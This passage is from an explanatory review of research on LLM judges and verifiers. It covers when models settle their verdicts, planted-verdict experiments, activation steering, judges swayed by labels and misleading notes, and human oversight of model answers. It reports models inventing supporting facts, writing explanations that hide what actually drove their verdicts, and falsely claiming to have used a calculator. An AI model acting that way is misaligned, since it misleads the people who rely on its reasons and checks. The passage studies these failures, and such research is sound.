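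Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment as it happened. They first used a simple rule, counting the model as committed once δ was large and had kept the same sign for three tokens. On the even-or-odd task, the verdict identified this way matched the final one 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Early confidence often reversed. Rules they tuned on the rerun's data did much better, but these may not work on tasks with a less rigid format.

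Forced answers from LLM judges can be unreliable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict from the first token anyway, it mostly favoured whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judges could write before deciding.

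If a judge has no preference yet, forcing it to answer creates one. This problem is most likely to affect A(0), the answer before any reasoning. A researcher could then mistake a bias towards the first response for an early verdict, or count the bias's later disappearance as a revised verdict.

Written reasoning also seems to affect a judge's verdict, even on easy comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to give verdicts without explanations. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly.

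### Is the rest a rationalisation?

By definition, no step after the commitment step changes the model's answer; if one did, the commitment step would come later. This is part of why everything the model writes after that step can look like post-hoc rationalisation. The experiments show how much text follows the commitment step, but not why the model wrote it.

Some of that text may be a real check. On the Harrow Street bridge, the model checks at step 8 whether "cars" means railway carriages, and concludes at step 9 that it doesn't. If the source had described a railway bridge, the same check might have reversed the verdict. If a model is right 95% of the time when it first becomes confident, even a check that catches every mistake will leave 95% of its answers unchanged. To find out whether a check is real, researchers would have to introduce an error before the commitment step and see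 whether the model catches it in later steps.

The fact that a model settled on its answer early is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On easy questions, early answers are usually correct. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of its tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of its accuracy. Datta and colleagues also tested the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where the answer never changed in 39% of cases, but only 5.2% of the final answers were right. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, the model had committed early in 8 of its 10 wrong answers.

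A probe can predict a decision before the model has made it, so a correct prediction does not show that the model has settled on its answer. Similarly, a lawyer who knows a judge well can often predict the ruling on the first day of a trial, when the judge may still be undecided. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that an LLM judge's activations before its verdict could predict whether the verdict would change if the two responses swapped places. The paper calls this a predictive signal, since the experiment did not show that the LLM judge used the information.

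A probe can also detect a decision later than the model made it. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the activations at different layers in 41 judges. The edits could change the verdict at earlier layers than those where the researchers could first read it, so the layer where a verdict becomes readable may not be where the model determines it. Layers are not reasoning steps, but a similar gap could make probe-based estimates of when a model decides too late.

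To make a convincing case that a model rationalised its answer, researchers would have to show that something other than the stated reasons produced the answer, or that the model would have kept it whatever its later steps had found. Evidence that the model settled on the answer early is not enough. The loan experiment shows that something other than the stated reasons produced the answer, but it doesn't measure when the model settled on it. The timing experiments do measure this, but most did not look for a hidden cause.

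None of these measurements shows that a model invented evidence. The answers were letters, numbers, search queries and tool names, and the researchers did not check the facts in the reasoning against a source. In the Harrow Street bridge case, the verifier could invent the line about vehicles above three tonnes at step 3 or step 9, and a probability curve alone would not reveal that the line was false.

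Knowing when a model settled on its verdict would still help once someone had found a false quotation, because it would show whether the quotation could have caused the verdict. If the model settled between steps 3 and 9, a false quotation at step 3 could have caused the verdict, while one at step 9 came too late to do so, though it might have kept the model from changing its answer. Even a late one might be an ordinary misquotation, not something invented to support the verdict.

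## What models write when the wrong verdict is planted

A researcher can test whether a verdict can produce false support by planting a wrong verdict, having the model write the reasons, and checking them against the evidence. None of the fingerprint studies described earlier combined these steps, but *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) did, using a language model that checks claims.

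### A model that fills in blanks

Devasier used LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which can write the parts of its answer in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks, in this case 64 tokens long. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the most probable prediction, and then recomputes the rest. Each prediction uses the words already in place on both sides, so a researcher can put a word anywhere in the row and the model will write the rest around it.

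Devasier took 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with question-and-answer evidence. LLaDA had to give a verdict of true or false and a justification of about 48 tokens. Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and let LLaDA write the justification. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then sorted the justifications.

| What the justification did | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradicted the planted verdict and supported the right one | 44% |
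| Defended the planted verdict with faulty logic | 37% |
| Defended it with facts that were not in the evidence | 13% |
| Failed in some other way | 6% |

One claim was that the UN had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. LLaDA defended the verdict "true" by repeating this fact and adding "indicating it has been removed", which did not follow.

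Another claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The evidence stated that she had been confirmed but contained no dates. To defend the planted verdict "false", LLaDA wrote, "She was confirmed on September 26, 2020." President Trump announced her nomination on that day, so the model may have confused two real dates. If so, the planted verdict led the model to give a different date, which it picked through faulty recall.

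The 13% figure depends on the grader. Devasier wrote the categories after reading about 50 justifications, but did not report how often the grader agreed with a person. The grader could also label a justification as cherry-picking, but there is no separate figure for that label in the results. Devasier defined the category for invented facts to include only those that supported the wrong verdict, so the count can't show whether models invent facts for the planted verdict more often than against it.

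### Whether the justification changes the verdict

Devasier also ran the test in reverse, supplying the justification and blanking out the verdict, along with words that would give it away, such as "true" and "refuted". LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time when given justifications it had written to fit wrong verdicts, compared with 97.1% when given justifications by human annotators. The stated reasons therefore had a large effect on the verdict.

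The 57.3% combines LLaDA's 17.2% accuracy on claims that the evidence supported with its 73.4% accuracy on those it refuted. These figures imply that about 29% of the claims were supported, so a model that always answered "refuted" would have scored about 71%. Devasier suggests that LLaDA tends to answer "refuted" when it has little information. Removing the telltale words makes that answer more likely for supported claims, because a refutation still contains words like "hoax", while a supporting justification loses most of what distinguishes it.

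On supported claims, the misleading justification and this tendency both favoured the wrong answer, so the 17.2% could reflect either or both. The refuted claims are more informative because the tendency favoured the right answer there, and LLaDA still gave the wrong one 26.6% of the time.

### Asking for the reasons first, and forcing them

Devasier asked LLaDA and two left-to-right models for the verdict and the justification in both orders. The table shows their accuracy.

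| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

With 500 claims, differences this small could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B also had its extended thinking mode on, so it could reason before writing either part. LLaDA filled in its verdict within the first few steps whichever order Devasier requested. When the justification came first on the page, a reader would see reasons leading to a verdict, although LLaDA had written the verdict before most of the reasons.

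In a further experiment, Devasier prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a certain share of the text.

| Text written before the verdict | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% |

The first quarter made no difference, probably because most of it was formatting. After that, LLaDA often favoured the right verdict at first and then abandoned it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this "refinement drift" and attributes it to errors in the justification, which the model then treats as part of the text it has to fit. This is plausible, because the reverse test showed that bad justifications can change the verdict. But 71.9% is very close to the score for always answering "refuted", so some of the decline may come from a tendency to give that answer. Separate accuracy figures for supported and refuted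 claims would help show whether it does.

A justification of 48 tokens is only two or three sentences, which leaves little room to notice a mistake and correct it. Devasier kept the justifications short because longer ones often stated the verdict outright. The results come from single runs, though LLaDA would have produced the same text every time. The experiments cover only one small diffusion model, and the delayed verdict followed an argument rather than a list of quotations, so we can't infer much about evidence locks from the decline.

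### Planted answers in ordinary models

A researcher can plant a verdict in a left-to-right model by adding it to the conversation as if the model had already written it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with three small models and multiple-choice questions. They inserted a reply in which the model named one option, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. They compared this answer with the one the model gave without a planted reply.

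The planted reply changed more answers than either an expert's suggestion or a hidden-looking tag that marked an option as correct. This may be partly because the user asked the model to explain an answer it had apparently given, whereas with the other two hints the user asked it to think step by step. The hints changed more answers on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where a model can check an option by calculation.

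Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained a probe on the models' activations from before the reasoning began, using only cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. The probe predicted which answers would change about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. They measured whether answers changed, so their results don't show how often the reasoning contained false facts.

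In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether 15 LLM judges would accept a planted verdict as their own. Each judge chose the better of two responses and explained its choice. Wu then told the judge that it had preferred the other response and asked why. Nine judges accepted the planted verdict in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had preferred Response A, it praised the response as "focused, clear, and relevant". This was the exception among 100 pilot cases, and the model changed its opinion rather than inventing a quotation. Still, the case shows that an LLM judge can argue fluently for either response from the same two texts.

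The judges may have caught the false statement by rereading their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a label at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six judges still objected almost every time.

People did much worse in a similar test. Wu asked 50 participants to choose between two AI responses, and on some trials showed them the one they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 cases. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in a response that called Lucifer a planet. The participants had no label to check and could not see the two responses side by side, so comparing them with the models is unfair to them.

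A model will also explain a choice it had no earlier reason to make. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Nothing in the text recorded a choice, and the models' later answers were spread across the ten options, so no particular choice existed until a model named one. The models then gave explanations that fitted whichever option they had named. When the researchers supplied a secret choice and a reason for it in advance, the models gave that reason, so they can report a real reason when there is one.

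### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

A model can read a planted verdict and dispute it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, instead changed the activations of the same five small models whose reasoning they had replaced with an ellipsis. They first recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these separately for questions that a model went on to answer yes and no, then took the difference:

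w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

If the activations for a new question point in the direction of w, the model will probably answer yes. The researchers scored this test by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The score was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour is acceptable. It was 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether statements about sport are plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped most.

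To change the answers, they took questions the models had answered correctly. While a model wrote its reasoning, they added a multiple of w to its activations x at every token:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. This steering reversed the answer in more than half of cases. Adding a random direction of the same length also reversed some answers, but fewer. Some reversals are expected if a strong enough disturbance makes a model guess.

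GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind the wrong answers on whether it contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from them. The table gives the counts for a random sample of 200.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one premise false | 47 | 108 |

The five cases in the top left must be grading errors, because true premises and valid logic can't lead to a wrong answer. When the grader graded the cases again, it gave the same label in 163 of the 200.

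The largest group of answers, which had both false premises and a faulty conclusion, became more common as the researchers pushed harder. Much of this group therefore probably reflects a general breakdown in the model's reasoning. One answer in it contained the non-word "choyevness".

The 47 cases in which false premises did support the wrong answer are closer to fabricated support. In one logic problem, Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. A verifier that did this would be misreporting its source. But the same group includes an answer equating "telling on people" with whistleblowing, which is a questionable opinion rather than an invented fact.

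In an earlier version of the experiment, Cox and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B on several tasks and had GPT-4 classify its reasoning on the sports questions. When asked whether the basketball player De'Aaron Fox could plausibly have scored with a bicycle kick, a move from soccer, the model wrote that bicycle kicks were common in basketball. In another case, it correctly wrote that Wayne Rooney was a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then judged it plausible that he had thrown one in the Super Bowl. Of 69 reversed answers, 31 were like the first example and 34 like the second. These proportions depend on the model, the task and how strongly the model is steered.

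### Did the answer produce the false premises?

The steering may have changed the facts the model drew on as well as its answer. If so, the model reasoned from false premises to the answer instead of inventing the premises to support it. Cox and colleagues considered this unlikely. To make Fox's bicycle kick plausible, the model has to place the player and the move in the same sport, and random damage to its knowledge would seldom do that. The model also did not assign everything to one sport.

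But the damage may not be random, because the direction w may represent a general idea, such as whether two things go together. When Cox and colleagues translated the directions into words, the "no" direction on the sports task gave "incompatible" and "impossible" in some models. They added w at every token, including those where the model was recalling facts, so w could have directly made the phrase "common in basketball" more likely, whether or not the model had already settled on an answer.

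The Rooney example is better evidence that steering can act on the answer itself, because the answer changed while the facts stayed correct. But such cases contain no fabricated support. A cleaner test would change the activations only before the reasoning begins.

The method also had little effect on gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study trained to reason at length. Steering it along w reversed only slightly more answers than steering it in a random direction. The team suspects that such models rely more on what they write, though a different way of steering might work better.

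### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku examined how a suggested answer can produce a false step by tracing which concepts inside the model influenced which others as it wrote. One problem required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. According to the news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the user also asked the model to double-check the solution, so the model was acting as a verifier.

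The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the trace, it got this number by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it would multiply the cosine by in the next step. When the researchers suppressed the concepts involved in that division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote steps leading to the new one. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested.

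The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. Someone checking the step to one decimal place would have accepted 0.8, although the model had not calculated it.

Without a suggested answer, the model still fabricated its support. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. So the suggestion determined which false step the model wrote.

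This is stronger evidence about mechanism than any of the grader's labels, because the researchers could change the suggested answer and follow the effect through the model. But it comes from a few short prompts, which the researchers chose because they already had a good idea of what they would find. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the trace may have missed some real calculation.

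### Why 13% is not a rate for ordinary use

When a researcher plants a verdict, the model has to defend it whether or not it would ever have chosen it. In ordinary use, a false verdict with invented support requires two things to happen:

P(wrong verdict and invented support) = P(wrong verdict) × P(invented support | wrong verdict)

LLaDA was wrong on 13.8% of claims in the verdict-first format when it chose its own verdict. If it invented facts for 13% of those wrong verdicts too, about 1.8% of all claims would get both a wrong verdict and invented facts. But the rate of invention probably differs between planted verdicts and the model's own.

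Most of the planted verdicts contradicted what LLaDA would have chosen, often on claims where the evidence was presumably clear and offered little support for the wrong side. LLaDA's own mistakes probably involve more ambiguous evidence, so it may have a real sentence to misread, like the one about the Harrow Street bridge reopening, and would then invent support less often. But LLaDA contradicted the planted verdict 44% of the time, and it would presumably contradict its own verdicts less often, leaving more cases where it might invent support.

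The formula also leaves out support that a verifier can invent for correct verdicts. Devasier planted only wrong verdicts and did not report how often LLaDA invented facts when it chose the verdict itself. If it invented facts in 10% of those justifications, planting the wrong verdict would account for only three of the 13 percentage points. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would plant each verdict in turn on the same claims and add a run in which the model chooses the verdict.

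## How AI and human checkers respond to a conclusion they are shown

In ordinary work, a checker is more likely to see someone else's conclusion than a verdict planted to look like its own. It may receive a label saying who wrote a text, a note from an earlier reviewer, or a finding from a software tool. Whoever sets up the checker can often leave this information out, as forensic laboratories do when they keep the first examiner's verdict from the second.

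### Labels that change verdicts but not reasons

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six LLM judges to choose the better of two responses and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each response a made-up label, for example that a human expert had written it or that it dated from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

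They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap. Their tables actually report a difference between two rates. For labels giving the date, it is:

shift = P(judge picks response 1 | 1 is new, 2 is old) − P(judge picks response 1 | 1 is old, 2 is new)

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this formula. If 40 of 100 verdicts followed the "new" label and 10 followed the "old" one, half the verdicts would have changed, but the shift would be only 30 points. The reported figures are therefore minimum estimates of how many verdicts changed. The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of the judges' reasons that explicitly mention the label.

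The table gives both measures for the date labels. All the shifts favour the response labelled as new.

| Judge | Shift on factual answers | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift on stories | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

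The date shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 71 points, but its reasons never mentioned it. Labels describing authors as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts on stories by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned them. Gender labels had little effect. Ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts on factual answers by only 3 points, although 46% of its reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity. How often a judge mentions a cue therefore may not reflect how much the cue shifted its verdicts.

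In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found the same pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both judges preferred newer responses. They also preferred experts to other people, people to language models, and language models to unknown sources. The reasons they gave almost always concerned the content of the responses rather than their age or source.

The two studies are good evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, but not of fabricated support, because neither reports checking whether the reasons were true. The judges in the 2026 study gave their verdict before their reason, but a judge that preferred a response because of its label and then called it clearer may have been right that it was clearer.

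### An earlier verdict that the judge could check

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that can inspect the evidence resist a misleading note. They used four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, along with tools to run code, query databases and open files. It judged the attempt three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. It then judged the attempt three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion.

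The note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks, and up to 40% in the worst case. In one example, an agent had to move a database, and the judge failed it even after confirming that all 200 rows had arrived. Judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even when the remark came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that an error was present influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for an error. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a domain expert's opinion had more effect than an earlier LLM judge's.

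To find out how the judges went wrong, a panel of three models compared each judge's work with and without the note and sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds:

- Over-trust: the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.
- Under-investigation: it stopped looking once something seemed to support the note.
- Hallucination: it invented evidence, or a requirement that the task did not include.

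Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, so hallucination can account for at most 25% and 33%. The two open models' errors were spread more evenly across the three kinds. These figures depend on the judgement of a panel that included Opus 4.7, but they suggest that when a strong judge accepts a wrong conclusion it was shown, it usually does so without inventing anything. Its notes on the evidence may be accurate even though its verdict is wrong, as with the people who scored an alleged victim's statement soundly but then decided whether to believe it based on the context.

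When judges took more steps to investigate, the Claude models gave in to the conclusion they were shown more often, and the open models gave in less often. Difficult cases may both require more steps and leave a judge less certain, so the Claude result doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible.

Other kinds of information have similar effects. Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that including an earlier score as background data pulled a judge's new score towards it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that when judges assessed answers about images, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Removing an earlier reviewer's verdict but leaving in the argument may therefore do little to reduce that reviewer's influence.

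### People who research an answer they have seen

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well people catch a model's mistakes. Their subject is scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable models.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. They first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

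The group with the list of suggested questions got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every one. Participants' research increased their confidence in the model's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. One participant used all the suggested questions, found nothing that specifically disputed the model's wrong answer, and concluded that it must be correct. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions would have helped.

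In a smaller experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely. The model alone got 75% right, and people who could consult it got 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both options got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they did not talk to the model. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

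A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without ever catching an error. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 65%. A model gets 70% right, including 70% of the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the strategy adds nothing to the model's own score.

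Every participant in the main experiment saw the model's answer, so the results can't show whether hiding it would have helped. The questions were also hard for non-experts, who might have done much worse without seeing the answer.

### A tool's alarms and assurances

A program that analyses code can mistakenly warn of a problem that does not exist or report that a missing safety check is in place. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond to each kind of mistake. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed. A model had to call each function vulnerable or safe, using notes from an analysis program. In some runs the researchers falsified the notes, then compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

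The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when the notes falsely said the missing check was present. False warnings that the check was missing helped it on the fixed functions, where it correctly cleared 79%, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The warnings prompted the model to look for the check, which it usually found.

Some models call almost everything vulnerable, which leaves little room for an alarm to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed:

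A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers fixed ones. A positive A means that false assurances are more persuasive than false alarms. Before testing seven new models, the team recorded its prediction that A would be positive. A averaged 0.16 across those models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. On average, false assurances made the models 11 percentage points more likely to answer "safe", while false alarms made them 6 points less likely to answer "vulnerable".

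deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When a separate request asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. So the main problem was that it didn't check the assurances, although it usually could have. Some assurances may also have been harder to refute, since showing that a check is missing means looking everywhere it might be.

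Brown and colleagues found the opposite on four of their five sets of tasks, where a note claiming the agent had failed reversed more correct verdicts than a note claiming it had succeeded. The difference may come from how specific the claims were. Liu and Gao's alarms were about particular operations, so a model could find the check and dismiss the alarm. A note saying only that an agent left "some of the task's requirements" unmet is much harder to rule out.

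Several plausible remedies did little. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection of flawed functions from 64% to 82% at first, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and could have been due to chance.

A separate checking step worked better. One request checked each of the tool's claims against the code. A second request then made the judgement, using the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain of 6 points was not statistically significant. In the development tests with deepseek-chat, listing the contradicted claims helped more than removing them.

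### Hiding the draft from the reviewer

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, applies the same idea to a model's own work. The model writes a draft, plans questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the factored version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft. For example, a draft might wrongly say that no cars crossed the Harrow Street bridge between 1974 and 1979, and one of the questions might be which vehicles the closure applied to. The model may repeat the mistake if it can see the draft, but otherwise it has to go back to the source or its own knowledge. According to Liu and Gao, this independence is essential to the method's effect.

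Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a whole review benefits from a fresh start. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched one.

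| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished work, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows is statistically clear. A second review was better in a new session than in the old one, but the data don't show that a new session is better than a single review in the original conversation, as the paper's first version reported. Song later excluded one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the review in a new session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

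The low scores may understate what the reviewers found, because any real flaw they reported counted as a false alarm unless Song had planted it. Song also cites Tsui's finding that models often left errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else supplied the text. This would be a reason to present a draft to a model as someone else's work, whether in the same session or a new one.

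### A judge's own earlier answers

Checking many items in one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each, but the model judging them then sees all its earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones, using twelve models and three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly mixed.

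When the conversation already contained earlier judgements, the model's most common answer to an item differed from its answer in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of the combinations tested. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was largest on items where a model had wavered in a fresh conversation. For two small models, Temkit replaced the earlier judgements with trivia questions and found a much smaller effect, so the judgements seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

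The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit describes a shift towards "no" and a tendency for models to follow their earlier answers. But by the paper's own formula and reported averages, all three kinds of history made "yes" more likely, with the largest rise after a history of mostly "no". In a separate measurement of two models' first-word probabilities, histories of either kind also raised the probability of "yes". The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts can change later ones, but weak evidence that a judge tends to repeat its earlier verdicts.

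Temkit also tested reordering, with three models judging 21 items in a single conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. When good and bad items alternated, there was no such trend. An accurate judge would produce both patterns, though Temkit interprets the rise as growing bias. Only the alternating order produced verdicts that differed significantly from those in fresh conversations, so the results don't show that reordering reduces bias. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the influence of earlier items but costs more.

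### When withholding costs accuracy

Information that misleads a checker in one case may correct it in another. Brown and colleagues gave the judge notes that always contradicted its first verdict, so the note was right whenever that verdict was wrong. They tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from false notes and measured both the harm from false notes and the benefit from correct ones.

| Protection | Right verdicts the note reversed | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
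|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass to audit "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Whether to show a note depends on how reliable it is. Let p be the chance that an earlier reviewer is right when the reviewer and the judge disagree. If the rates in the first row hold, showing the note improves accuracy when

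0.30p > 0.18(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.375. If the reviewer is right in half of the disagreements, showing the note adds 6 correct verdicts per 100 disagreements. If the reviewer is right in only a fifth, it costs about 8, though the instruction not to defer would cut this loss to about 2.

This calculation covers only accuracy and leaves out the loss of independence. Like the trusting fingerprint verifier, a judge that has seen an earlier verdict can no longer check it independently. Brown and colleagues also found that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so in many of the other cases the judge may have deferred to a note that happened to be right.

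Reference answers and scoring rubrics are harder to withhold, because a judge may need them. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how each affected judges' accuracy on pairs of responses where the better one was known. They also had a model rewrite the worse response to exploit the reference answer or the rubric, for example by copying the reference's style without improving the substance. Reference answers made all six judges more accurate on the original pairs and less accurate on the altered ones. Rubrics usually had the same two effects, but smaller.

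Whether a reference answer helped more than it hurt depended on the judge. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 1.7 points on the altered ones. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, by 0.6 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 4.5 on the altered ones. At these rates, the reference would improve DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy unless about three-quarters of the pairs were altered to exploit it, but it would reduce DeepSeek-R1's once about a ninth were. Responses that resemble the reference without being better may become common if a judge's scores are used to train another model, because that model can learn to produce whatever earns a high score.

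Li and colleagues also found that judges penalised valid solutions that differed from the reference answer. Like a suspect's fingerprint, a reference answer is necessary for the check but also suggests to the checker what to look for.

### Showing the conclusion later

Showing a checker the information only after its first judgement might keep some of the information's value. In development tests, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit each function without the notes, then reconsider with them. This was the only approach that made true notes clearly useful, raising accuracy by 5 points. It also raised detection under false assurances by 5 points, while the separate checking step raised it by 13. The model still saw the false claims before its final verdict, and nothing required it to check them.

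*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) tested whether the order of information affects people's estimates. Its 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile, and saw a misleading number, called an anchor, either before or after some background information. The researchers divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a score of 0 means the person repeated the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. Delaying the anchor therefore reduced its influence, whereas the irrelevant details about an offender biased people's judgements equally whenever they appeared. The two tasks differ in many ways, and the anchoring participants did not have to record a judgement before seeing the anchor.

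Wu and colleagues also argue that a language model can never fully ignore an anchor that comes before a question, because some information from the anchor reaches the point where the model answers. Their proof is not convincing, because later processing could cancel out that information. They also estimate that an anchor contributes at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) to a typical model's answer, which cannot be true of a yes-or-no verdict, since it can carry at most about 0.69 nats. Leaving a cue out of the prompt is still the safe way to rule out its influence.

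### Beliefs that nobody can leave out of the prompt

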